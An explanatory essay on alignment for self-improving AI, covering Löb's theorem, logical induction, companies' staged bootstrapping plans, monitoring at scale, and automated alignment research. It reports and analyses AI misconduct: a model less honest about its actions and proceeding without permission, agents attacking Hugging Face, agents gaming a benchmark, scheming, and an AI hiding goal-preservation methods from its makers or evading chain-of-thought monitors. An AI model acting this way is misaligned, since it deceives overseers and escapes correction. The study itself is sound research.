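The system accepts only what *T* proves, so *T* must prove the statement in step 2 for every action the new version might take. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this. Write □*φ* for the sentence "*T* proves *φ*", which *T* can express by representing proofs as numbers, and write ⊢ for "proves". Löb's theorem is

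if *T* ⊢ □*φ* → *φ*, then *T* ⊢ *φ*.

In words, if *T* can prove that *φ* would be true if *T* proved it, then *T* can already prove *φ*. The derivation needs a sentence that refers to itself and three properties of □, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- If *T* proves *φ*, then *T* proves □*φ* (the rule of necessitation).
- *T* proves □(*φ* → *χ*) → (□*φ* → □*χ*) (axiom K).
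- *T* proves □*φ* → □□*φ* (axiom 4).

The theorem then follows in five steps:

1. Let *ψ* be a sentence that amounts to "if *T* proves this sentence, then *φ*". *T* proves *ψ* ↔ (□*ψ* → *φ*).
2. By necessitation and axiom K, *T* proves □*ψ* → (□□*ψ* → □*φ*). By axiom 4, □*ψ* implies □□*ψ*, so *T* proves □*ψ* → □*φ*.
3. Now suppose that *T* proves □*φ* → *φ*. Together with step 2, this gives □*ψ* → *φ*.
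4. By step 1, that is equivalent to *ψ*, so *T* proves *ψ*. By necessitation, *T* also proves □*ψ*.
5. From □*ψ* and □*ψ* → *φ*, *T* proves *φ*.

Let *φ* be "*b* is safe". *T* can prove "if *T* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe" only if it already proves that *b* is safe. The system would therefore need a separate safety proof for each action its successor might take, including actions the system cannot foresee. If *T* did prove this conditional for every possible action, it would also prove that harmful actions, such as burning down the laboratory, are safe.

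*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, notes that the agent cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the rewrite was sound. It could not approve even an exact copy of itself by this argument, so the new version's extra speed does not cause the difficulty.

The theorem also rules out some disastrous reasoning. Suppose a system must press a button on any one day, and accepts in advance whatever its later versions will prove. Today's version reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or prove that a later one will. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it does nothing. Every later version reasons the same way, so none presses the button. MIRI's researchers called this the procrastination paradox.

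The obstacle also affects theories of knowledge and belief. Standard logics of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true, written □*φ* → *φ*, where □ means "the agent knows". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several widely used logics become inconsistent once agents can reason about self-referential sentences, and presents two replacements that avoid this. An agent that reasons about itself needs a consistent logic, but it also needs a way to decide which successors to build.

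### Weaker successors and fixed supervisors

A system can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Adding the axiom "if *T*₀ proves *φ*, then *φ*" to a theory *T*₀ for every sentence *φ* gives a stronger theory, *T*₁. A system that uses *T*₁ can approve a successor that uses *T*₀, because the new axioms let it infer *φ* from the fact that *T*₀ proves *φ*. Adding the corresponding axioms about *T*₁ gives *T*₂, and so on. A system that starts with *T*₁₀₀ can approve 100 rewrites in a row, each to a weaker theory.

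Each rewrite gives up some theorems. *T*₁ can prove that *T*₀ is consistent, for example, while *T*₀ cannot prove this about itself. These losses would probably matter little in engineering, so the later versions might design computer chips as well as the earlier ones. The more serious problem is that the makers determine the number of rewrites when they choose the first theory. After the last one, the system must stop improving itself in this way or abandon its rule.

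Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also presented two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents. *Paradoxes of rational agency* reports that each agent in these sequences can justify activating the next, and that no agent's proving power falls below a level chosen at the start. Löb's theorem therefore does not rule out an endless chain of approvals, though an agent in such a sequence still cannot endorse everything provable in its own theory.

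*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the new version think while the old one keeps the power to act. The old version then only needs to accept the judgement that a particular action is permissible, not give its successor general permission to act. A machine that rewrites itself could get a similar effect by never rewriting certain parts of its code.

Having the fixed part check each proof before the system acts avoids the obstacle, because a system that has checked a proof that *b* is safe has itself proved it. But the part that makes the final decision never improves, and it may be too slow for a system that makes thousands of decisions a second. It also applies whatever definition of "safe" its makers gave it at the start.

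### Trust that falls short of certainty

An agent could instead approve a successor for being very probably safe. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that a probabilistic agent would trust its successors.

Probabilities do not remove every paradox. One remaining paradox comes from the sentence "this system gives this sentence a probability below one half". If the system gave it 40 per cent and knew that exactly, it would know the sentence was true and should be certain of it. If the system gave it 60 per cent and knew that, it would know the sentence was false. The system can avoid the contradiction by giving the sentence almost exactly 50 per cent and knowing its own probability only approximately. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász developed a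 consistent framework for this kind of reasoning, but no computer could carry it out.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that a computer could in principle run to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. If nobody has an efficient way to predict distant digits of π, for example, the algorithm learns to give a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a particular distant digit is 7. It treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. It sets these prices so that no efficient trading strategy with limited potential losses can make unlimited profits.

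An algorithm that meets this condition is called a logical inductor. If its axioms are consistent, it becomes almost certain that no proof up to a given length leads to a contradiction, even when that length grows extremely fast. It can learn to rely on stronger theories in the same way, but it never becomes certain that its axioms are free of contradictions in proofs of every length. Mathematicians similarly rely on theories that have worked for a long time but that they can't prove consistent.

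Trusting a future self requires more than expecting its beliefs to be right on average. Suppose a system gives a mathematical claim about a safety design a probability of 50 per cent, and thinks that more thought is equally likely to move this to 90 or to 10 per cent. The average is still 50 per cent, but *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that a system can meet this kind of condition without trusting its future beliefs. It might now think that, even if it later settled on 90 per cent, the claim would still have only a 50 per cent chance of being true.

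Logical inductors have a stronger property. If the system supposes that its later probability for a statement will be above 90 per cent, its present probability for that statement, on that supposition, is at least about 90 per cent. The bound has to be approximate because the present system can refer to its later beliefs only with limited precision. This small imprecision lets it trust those beliefs without paradox.

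Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, the bounds on how long that takes are poor, and it does not choose actions. Good beliefs would also not be enough for a safety design, because a system might have excellent reasons to accept its successor's mathematics without any reason to think the successor will have the same goals.

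### Agents with no reason to change themselves

Demski and colleagues studied agents that use updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. Suppose someone who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads.

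Before the toss, an agent that would pay after heads expects to gain 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. An agent that considers only its present situation will refuse to pay after heads, so if it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would have reason to become one that pays. An updateless agent already pays, so this problem gives it no reason to change.

Demski and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is simple for an agent that chooses its responses to every possible situation in one calculation, but no powerful agent could realistically make that calculation. For an agent that chooses one response at a time, the proof needs much stronger assumptions. It assumes, among other things, that a modification changes only one response and that the agent in effect knows how good its best future choice will be before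 knowing what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

A set of research notes, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to misjudge this value by *ε*. The agent might then prefer a modification, but by no more than *ε*. This preference disappears only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

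These theorems are far from describing a system that improves itself. They assume that a modification matters only through the behaviour it produces, and that the agent can already produce any behaviour directly. A real system would rewrite itself because it cannot yet work out the best action, or cannot do so fast enough. The theorems also allow the agent to be indifferent to a modification, so a small outside incentive might be enough for it to make the change. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that even the more realistic results they hope to prove next would be "woefully unrealistic".

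### Testing and narrower proofs

Real systems will probably rely mostly on evidence and tests when they rewrite themselves. Companies that train neural networks prove very little about them, and people rely on their own future judgement without proof.

The best argument for proof is that a small risk in each rewrite adds up over many rewrites. Suppose a system will rewrite itself 1,000 times and its makers want a 99 per cent chance that its goal survives every time. If each rewrite carries the same independent risk, that risk must be no more than about one in 100,000. The makers would need to see about 300,000 successful rewrites in a row to establish this from experience alone with 95 per cent confidence. A valid proof about the method of rewriting could cover all 1,000 in advance, provided its assumptions held.

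This calculation assumes that nobody can undo a failure. A company that can restore old versions can tolerate a higher failure rate, but only if someone notices the failures, and a version whose goal has changed may hide them. Demski and colleagues also point out that a system cannot learn how good a permanent change is by trying it on itself, because at any finite time some of the consequences are still to come.

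Tests can also measure the wrong thing. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, studied programming agents that edit their own code. Earlier methods favoured versions that scored well on programming tests, on the assumption that these would lead to the best later versions. The paper found that a version's score does not always match its potential for further improvement, and proposed a measure that takes the version's descendants into account.

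A version that behaves safely could still have unsafe descendants. Researchers can build and test many descendants of a programming agent because mistakes do little harm. With a system that might escape control, they need to judge whether building its descendants is safe before they do it.

Proofs may become more practical as AI gets better at writing them. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in verification and large language models makes this a good time to reconsider programs that inspect and modify themselves. If every modification had to come with a proof, people could prove properties of the whole system even as it changed.

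The Löbian obstacle need not arise if the proof concerns a narrow, fixed property. To prove that its new code never writes to a certain file, a program doesn't have to endorse every conclusion the new code might reach. So proof is well suited to the mechanical parts of a safety design, such as access controls and the records people use to review the system's actions. It is much harder to apply to a neural network's goals, because nobody can yet write down what the proof should establish.

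### The AI's own alignment problem

An AI that considers rewriting itself is in much the same position as its makers. It is trying to get a more capable system to pursue its goal, and it cannot predict everything that system will do. If it cares about the result, it has its own reason to solve the alignment problem or to wait until it can. It would face the problem again at each rewrite, with a more capable successor each time.

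Some people see this as a reason for optimism. People might need to solve alignment only for the first system that can improve itself, since a well-aligned one would refuse to build a successor it could not trust and would want to work with people on the problem. Even a badly aligned AI might improve itself slowly, which would give people more time to notice what was wrong with it.

The AI might find the problem easier than its makers did. It could work faster, and its goal might be simple enough to copy exactly. A paperclip maximiser could copy a formula for counting paperclips, whereas its makers had to convey everything they value. It would still have to make sure its successor applied the formula to the right objects after learning a very different description of the world. If the AI is a neural network, access to its own parameters does not mean it understands them better than people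 do. An AI hiding from its makers would also have to do this research in secret.

An AI could find a way to preserve its own goals without helping people choose what those goals are. For example, an AI that wants approval could use a perfect method of passing on its goals to build successors that also want approval. People would benefit only if they learned the method and could use it to give an AI the goals they wanted. The AI would have reason to hide the method if it expected people to use it to replace its goal.

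The argument also depends on the AI being cautious enough not to rewrite itself until it knows how to preserve its goal. It may be able to improve itself before then, and it may not recognise the danger, or may recognise it and accept it. Suppose the AI expects a 30 per cent chance of achieving its goal if it waits, because a rival will probably overtake it. If it rewrites itself now, it expects a 60 per cent chance that its goal will survive and, if so, a 90 per cent chance of achieving it. Rewriting gives it a 54 per cent chance of success, so it goes ahead despite a 40 per cent risk that its successor will have a different goal.

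Some systems, such as those trained only to finish their present task, would not see a problem because they do not care about their successors' goals. If people ask such a system to design a more capable successor, it can do so without considering whether the successor will share its goals or the goals of the people who asked. The same applies to an AI that writes whatever code scores best while the company chooses and installs each rewrite.

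An indifferent AI helper would not sabotage a safety design, but it would also have no motive to stop when it could not tell whether its successor would be safe. Its makers would have to train it to stop in such cases or decide for themselves when to stop.

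## Plans to align stronger AI with the help of weaker AI

If an AI has no motive to stop before building an unsafe successor, people have to decide when to stop. AI companies' published plans leave this decision to people but give AI more and more of the research. In this staged form of bootstrapping, a system about as capable as a good human researcher works on alignment under supervision, and its results help people make the next, somewhat more capable system safe enough to use.

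### Why work in stages

The alternative is to build a superintelligence and ask it for the whole design at once. *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, an imagined conversation, starts with someone telling a superintelligence to write the best source code it can for an aligned AI, and to make the code as easy to verify as possible. Even an unaligned superintelligence would be very good at predicting what convinces people, so people could not easily tell its answer from an aligned system's.

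In the staged plan, people ask for less at a time from a system they have a better chance of supervising. They can test a new training method on existing models before relying on it, and go back if it fails. But the later stages still involve systems far more capable than people, and by then much of the evidence that these systems are safe will come from earlier AI.

Leike set out the staged plan in 2022. He used the business term "minimal viable product" for an AI aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. It would not have to surpass the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. It would not need internet access, and it could withhold some of its knowledge as long as it sometimes said something helpful. Leike thought alignment research had more good ideas than people to pursue them, so a company with such a system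 could make progress by buying computing power.

Leike also pointed out a drawback. People running alignment experiments spend most of their time on the same kind of work as other AI researchers, so a system that speeds up alignment research is close to one that speeds up AI research in general. He expected companies to automate AI research anyway, in which case automating alignment research would not change the overall pace.

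Carlsmith compares two paths to an aligned superintelligence. On the first, people do all the alignment research themselves. On the second, they start by building an AI that safely does such research at least as well as the top human experts. An aligned superintelligence would itself be such an AI, so building an AI that meets this standard cannot be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. Anyone who could complete the first path could therefore complete the second, and the second might be possible even if the first is not.

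This is a good argument for choosing the easier target, but it doesn't show that people can reach it or that they would know when they had. Carlsmith also grants that building an AI to do a job is sometimes more work than doing the job yourself, as with folding laundry. He thinks alignment is different because it is very hard for people alone, and an AI that could do the research would help a great deal.

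*Bootstrapped Alignment* bases the staged plan on Goodhart's law. It assumes that an AI aligned by optimising a measure will go wrong if the optimisation is strong enough. Methods such as debate can then produce only "weakly" aligned AI, which is safe because it hasn't been optimised too strongly. People would use this AI to find a design that is sound by construction. The danger is that developers might make the weakly aligned AI too capable, probably without noticing.

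### The companies' plans

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to carry out Leike's plan. The team, led by Leike and OpenAI's then chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike, who moved to Anthropic, said that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

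In *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, Fowler observed that Superalignment, which others praised as a safety effort, could also be seen as a commitment to build and deploy automated researchers within a few years. He expected companies to use the first powerful systems immediately to produce the second generation, which would leave behind people without a general theory of alignment.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay, accepts that no such theory is likely to arrive in time. Its title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters. Anthropic would train a model with existing methods and then look for signs of misalignment in many ways, including examining the model's internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If it found a warning sign, it would look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again until the signs disappeared. It would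 keep monitoring the model once it was in use.

The plan depends on two claims, which Anthropic says it is not certain of. One is that the process will probably reach a model with no warning signs after fairly few attempts. The other is that such a model is very likely to be aligned.

The number of attempts Anthropic needs is evidence about whether the model that passes is aligned. Suppose the tests catch 99 per cent of misaligned models and pass every aligned one. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, Anthropic will need about two attempts on average, and the model that passes is 99 per cent likely to be aligned. If only one attempt in 100 produces an aligned model, Anthropic will need about 50 on average, and the model that passes is only about 50 per cent likely to be aligned.

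This assumes that the attempts are independent and the tests stay equally good. Finding the cause of each failure should make later attempts better, but changing the training until a model passes the tests can select for one that evades them. Anthropic thinks it might be able to repeat the process thousands of times without weakening the tests much if it had excellent versions of all of them. With only two or three tests, a handful of attempts could be too many.

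Anthropic intends this method, the bumpers, for systems at about the level of human experts. It expects the method to become unreliable for systems that reason much better than people, and hopes that the expert-level systems will by then have helped to find better methods. Its plan for the stronger systems is therefore mostly to have AI work out how to align them.

OpenAI's current plan similarly relies on AI. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, writes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training to new situations. He thinks people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He wants to direct automated research towards new alignment methods and build up safety cases for more capable systems step by step.

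OpenAI's main way of checking its models is becoming less reliable. The company reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and avoids training on that reasoning so that the model has no direct incentive to disguise it. Pachocki reports that newer models can do more without written reasoning and are getting better at manipulating what they write. He hopes to improve the method and combine it with monitors that examine a model's internal activity.

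Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a full safety case, but doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not the model's later use.

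According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's guidelines for training frontier AI safely, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models' work, so they can remove its effects. This precaution is especially important in staged bootstrapping, because one generation can pass its faults to the next through the data it generates and the grades it gives.

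OpenAI has since begun to put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape the systems that contain models in training, which is a modest way of using present AI to make later AI safer.

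### How much of the research AI already does

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

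Running time is a better measure of how much OpenAI uses its agents than of how much they achieve. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities and judged the results. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

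Anthropic published its own figures eleven days later, using a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works entirely alone). At level 4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached this level in 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude was at level 3 or above, meaning it at least collaborated with people. It had not reached level 5 in any area Anthropic measured.

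There is no standard way to measure this, and using AI to assess AI's work could distort the result. Anthropic acknowledges that risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Both companies' figures also cover AI research in general, so they do not show how well AI does alignment research.

People directly supervise only a small part of the work that AI agents do at Anthropic. In August, its most-used internal platform ran about 30,000 agents at any one time. An automated monitor checked each action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reached a person. The staged plan has people supervise AIs that do research, but at this scale they mostly supervise the automated monitoring systems.

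### How errors build up over generations

A staged plan can fail because each generation is slightly less faithful to the intended goal than people think. Suppose each generation keeps the goal with probability *p*, independently of the others, and nobody can restore a lost goal. The goal then survives *n* generations with probability *pⁿ*. For 20 generations, this is about 36 per cent if *p* is 0.95 and 82 per cent if *p* is 0.99.

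People can improve these odds by testing each generation before they use it to build the next. Suppose 5 per cent of new systems have lost the goal, a test catches a fraction *c* of these, and people replace every system that fails with a new attempt. If the test passes every sound system, the chance that an accepted system is sound is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × (1 − *c*)).

A test that catches half of the faulty systems raises this chance from 95 to 97.4 per cent. Over 20 generations, this small gain raises the goal's chance of survival from 36 to 59 per cent. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

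| Risk of losing the goal in each generation | Tests | Chance that the goal survives 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 36% |
| 1% | None | 82% |
| 5% | One that catches half of the faulty systems | 59% |
| 5% | Three of these, with independent errors | 88% |
| 5% | Three of these, which all miss the same faults | 59% |
| 5% at first, then halved each time | None | 90% |
| 1% at first, then a fifth higher each time | None | 13% |

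As with reviewers, extra tests help only if they catch different faults. Anthropic's plan therefore calls for largely independent methods, and for researchers to build deliberately misaligned models to find out which faults all the methods would miss.

Failures in different generations can also have a common cause. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the training method is flawed in a way that ruins every generation, and otherwise nothing goes wrong. The goal then has a 95 per cent chance of surviving all 20 generations, much better than if the failures were independent. But if the method is flawed, using it again won't help, and tests based on the same mistaken idea may not reveal the flaw.

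The last two rows matter most to the dispute over bootstrapping. If each generation's research halves the risk for the next, the goal has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving any number of generations. If the risk grows because each system is harder to understand than the one before, a low initial risk is not enough. In the last row, the risk starts at 1 per cent and reaches about 32 per cent by the twentieth generation.

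People might also repair a fault after they have started using the system. If each generation after a failure has a 20 per cent chance of regaining the goal, the chance that the current system has the right goal settles at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80 per cent. This requires a faulty system to allow the repair and to do no irreversible harm in the meantime. The chance that no generation ever loses the goal is still 36 per cent.

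OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused employees' access, used the failures to build new tests, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and then restored limited access. This is how correction between generations should work, but the company found the faults only because they appeared while people could still switch the model off.

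### Whether companies will stop when a check fails

This testing is useful only if companies act on bad results, and critics expect competition to stop them from doing so. They argue that when one company builds an AI that can do human-level research, its nearest rival will probably be only months behind. At that point and at every later stage, the leader will have the same reason it has today to keep its AI working on greater capability.

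They add that companies already employ plenty of human-level researchers and assign only a small share of them to alignment, so nobody should expect companies to treat AI researchers differently. Anthropic has given computing figures for only one week, in July 2026, when about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research went to safety, or about 12 per cent if only AI-driven research counts. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and some safety research needs experts more than computers.

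Devoting a small share of resources to alignment might still be enough. A company that always devotes 5 per cent will get much more from it once AI does the research, just as it will from the rest. If a shortage of computing power slows capability work more than alignment work, alignment could catch up. Whether it does depends on how quickly the alignment problem gets harder as systems improve, which nobody knows.

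Companies do sometimes pause training or cancel a release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI afterwards paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes an interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI held the model back even though, in thezvi's view, Anthropic then had the strongest model.

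Still, these faults would also have annoyed customers. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called the decision part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. A harder test would be a model that customers love but that seems, on uncertain evidence, to be hiding something from its developers.

Pausing work on one model can also move work to others. In August OpenAI restricted work on an earlier Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the following week, but increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of that drop. OpenAI concludes that any discussion of pacing AI should cover what companies do with the computing power they free up.

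Pachocki says OpenAI has chosen not to focus on making its models better at mathematics because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research are more urgent. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on his essay, replies that competition is pushing companies towards self-improving AI, and that an automated alignment researcher requires very similar technology. Slowing work on one therefore tends to slow the other, so it is hard to build the alignment researcher first.

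### Where critics and defenders differ

Some critics reject the plan without predicting which step will fail. Companies turn to AI because they suspect alignment may be too hard for people, and they intend to solve it with an untried method. These critics argue that people usually underestimate problems they don't understand and overestimate methods they haven't tried, and that a failure here could kill everyone. One critic compares the companies to engineers who plan to land on the Moon in wooden rockets and consider switching from maple to oak good progress.

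This is a fair objection to confidence in the plan, but it also applies to the alternatives. Nobody has aligned a superintelligence through human research alone or kept a worldwide pause on AI in place for decades. Another defence is that bootstrapping is the least bad option for a company whose rivals would do worse. The same critic says he understands that position but thinks it is wrong. He also objects that companies do not openly admit how risky the plan is, which makes it harder for everyone to agree to slow down. Pachocki has since come fairly close to admitting it, writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

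Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI object to the first step. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training does not give an AI the goals its developers intend. If so, an AI good enough to do alignment research will already have its own goals, and people would be asking it to help replace those goals with theirs. Some people go further and believe that any AI capable of serious science would scheme, meaning it would deceive its developers to gain power.

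Carlsmith replies that an AI needs more than scientific ability to scheme. It must also understand its situation, make plans and care about outcomes far in the future. An AI can contribute to long-term research by working on one limited task at a time, without having long-term aims itself. In 2025 he thought that existing models were very unlikely to be scheming, and that automated researchers, if they arrived soon, would probably be built in much the same way as those models. His essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* addresses the related worry that an AI's motives will be too alien for it to be safe.

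If the stronger view about science is right, AI should be able to do little serious research without scheming. AI that completes well-defined tasks lasting several days is some evidence against this view, but these tasks fall well short of the best human research. Also, a model that schemed successfully would look much like one that wasn't scheming.

Carlsmith's fallback is to use AI that may be scheming, but only for work that people can check very reliably, and to stop as soon as this work produces a way to rule scheming out. He says the idea should scare people and that their first response should be to look for another plan.

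The two sides also disagree about how much theory is needed to build the first AI researcher. If building it takes deep new ideas that can't be tested by experiment, and people need AI to find those ideas, then the plan is circular unless a weaker AI can find them. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that a lot of ordinary experimental work will be enough for this first system, and that more of the theory can come later. People who think alignment requires a deep understanding of minds and goals from the start have little reason to share his optimism.

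Carlsmith points out that few people ever expected humans to align a superintelligence entirely on their own. The early idea of a seed AI that stays aligned as it improves itself also leaves much of the work to AI. He suggests that much of the resistance to automated alignment research comes from people who think its supporters want to hand the work to AI before it is aligned well enough.

His main reason for handing any of this research to AI is that if AI greatly accelerates work on capabilities while safety research still depends on a small number of people, those people will run out of time. But he also thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rush through automated alignment research while AI is rapidly improving itself, so he wants companies to slow down even if the automation succeeds. Critics who want a pause would agree with him about slowing down. They disagree with him about what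 to do if the pause is short or never comes, when he would still rely on AI to do much of the research.

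## What AI systems have done when given safety research

How far people can rely on AI for alignment research depends partly on how well it does such work now, and on why it sometimes does it poorly. An AI may lack the skill. It may have the skill but aim at a proxy, such as a test score. Or it may know the work is unsound and try to hide this.

The remedy depends on why the research failed. A more capable AI would help if the AI lacked skill, and a better measure would help if it was optimizing a proxy. Neither would stop an AI that meant to mislead, and greater capability would make such an AI more dangerous. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* also distinguishes failures by what people know afterwards. People know they have failed if the research finds no solution, but undetected errors leave them confident in an unsafe system.

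Researchers can often tell whether an AI lacked skill or was pursuing a proxy if they compare a score the AI could see with a check it could not. Unskilled work does badly on both, while work aimed at a proxy does well on the score but badly on the check. An AI that intends to mislead can produce the same results as one pursuing a proxy, so researchers need other evidence to detect intent, such as what the AI writes while it reasons or what it tries to conceal.

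### Ten faults with a score for each

The most encouraging results come from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them reduce ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy, claims that a source does not support, and susceptibility to "jailbreaks" (prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will comply).

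For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and received a score before trying again. The agents could see one another's results and reuse one another's code.

The score combined three to five public benchmarks for the fault. If a model scored *b* on a benchmark before training and *s* afterwards, and a perfect score was 1, the method had closed this fraction of the gap:

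(*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 50 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 4 per cent on a third would have an ordinary average of 35 per cent but a geometric mean of 22 per cent. If a method closed none of the gap on any one benchmark, its score was zero. An agent therefore gained little by exploiting a weakness in one test.

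The agents knew which benchmarks would be used for scoring but never saw the test questions. They submitted a trained model to a separate program, which returned only scores. They could not train the model on answers from a stronger AI, and a monitor read their code before it ran. They also had to describe each method in a short paper before they knew how well it worked, which kept them from inventing a rationale to fit the result.

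The researchers kept another benchmark for each fault in files that the agents' programs had no permission to read. On all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. The researchers then chose one leading method per fault for two more tests. First, they applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the methods still helped on the hidden benchmark. Second, they had another AI invent new situations and try to provoke the fault in conversations of up to five turns. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every fault and length of conversation. The conversations are the more independent test, because the researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose the methods.

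The agents' work on deception dealt with a small model that could name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but agreed that it was Sydney when a user applied pressure or planted the false statement in a document. Training the model to resist such claims could teach it to contradict everything. The winning method avoided this by training the model on pairs of examples that differed only in whether the planted statement was true, so the model had to correct the false statement and accept the true one. This method closed 82 per cent of the gap.

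Current AI systems can do useful safety research when people have already worked out how to measure the fault. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had not seen, so the agents had not merely learned to raise a score.

Some of the improvement may have come with losses in other abilities that were too small for the researchers' checks to detect. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow detailed instructions, but with the number of questions they used, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 percentage points to count as clear. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop could be noise, but chance alone would rarely make all ten scores fall.

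### The comparison with human researchers

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person could spend up to eight hours on an idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The researchers acknowledge that this was not a direct comparison. The human experts submitted a written proposal and never saw how it performed, while the agents made about 150 scored attempts for each fault and could learn from every one. The agents' result is also the highest of those noisy scores, which inflates it as the selection calculation describes. For three of the faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability. An expert who had seen that result might have fixed the problem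 with a small change.

On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both centred on training the model towards the answers it gave when nobody was pressing it. The agents' advantage may therefore have come more from cheap, repeated testing than from better ideas. Such testing is still valuable, and an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for an expert. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, but those agents could read the same literature and abandon the idea if something else worked better.

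The researchers suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Under this arrangement, people still supply the criterion for judging the methods.

### Loopholes in the scores

In other experiments in the same study, the agents' success depended heavily on how it was measured. In one, the researchers scored a team of agents on a single benchmark for "prompt injection", a fault in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 11.9 per cent.

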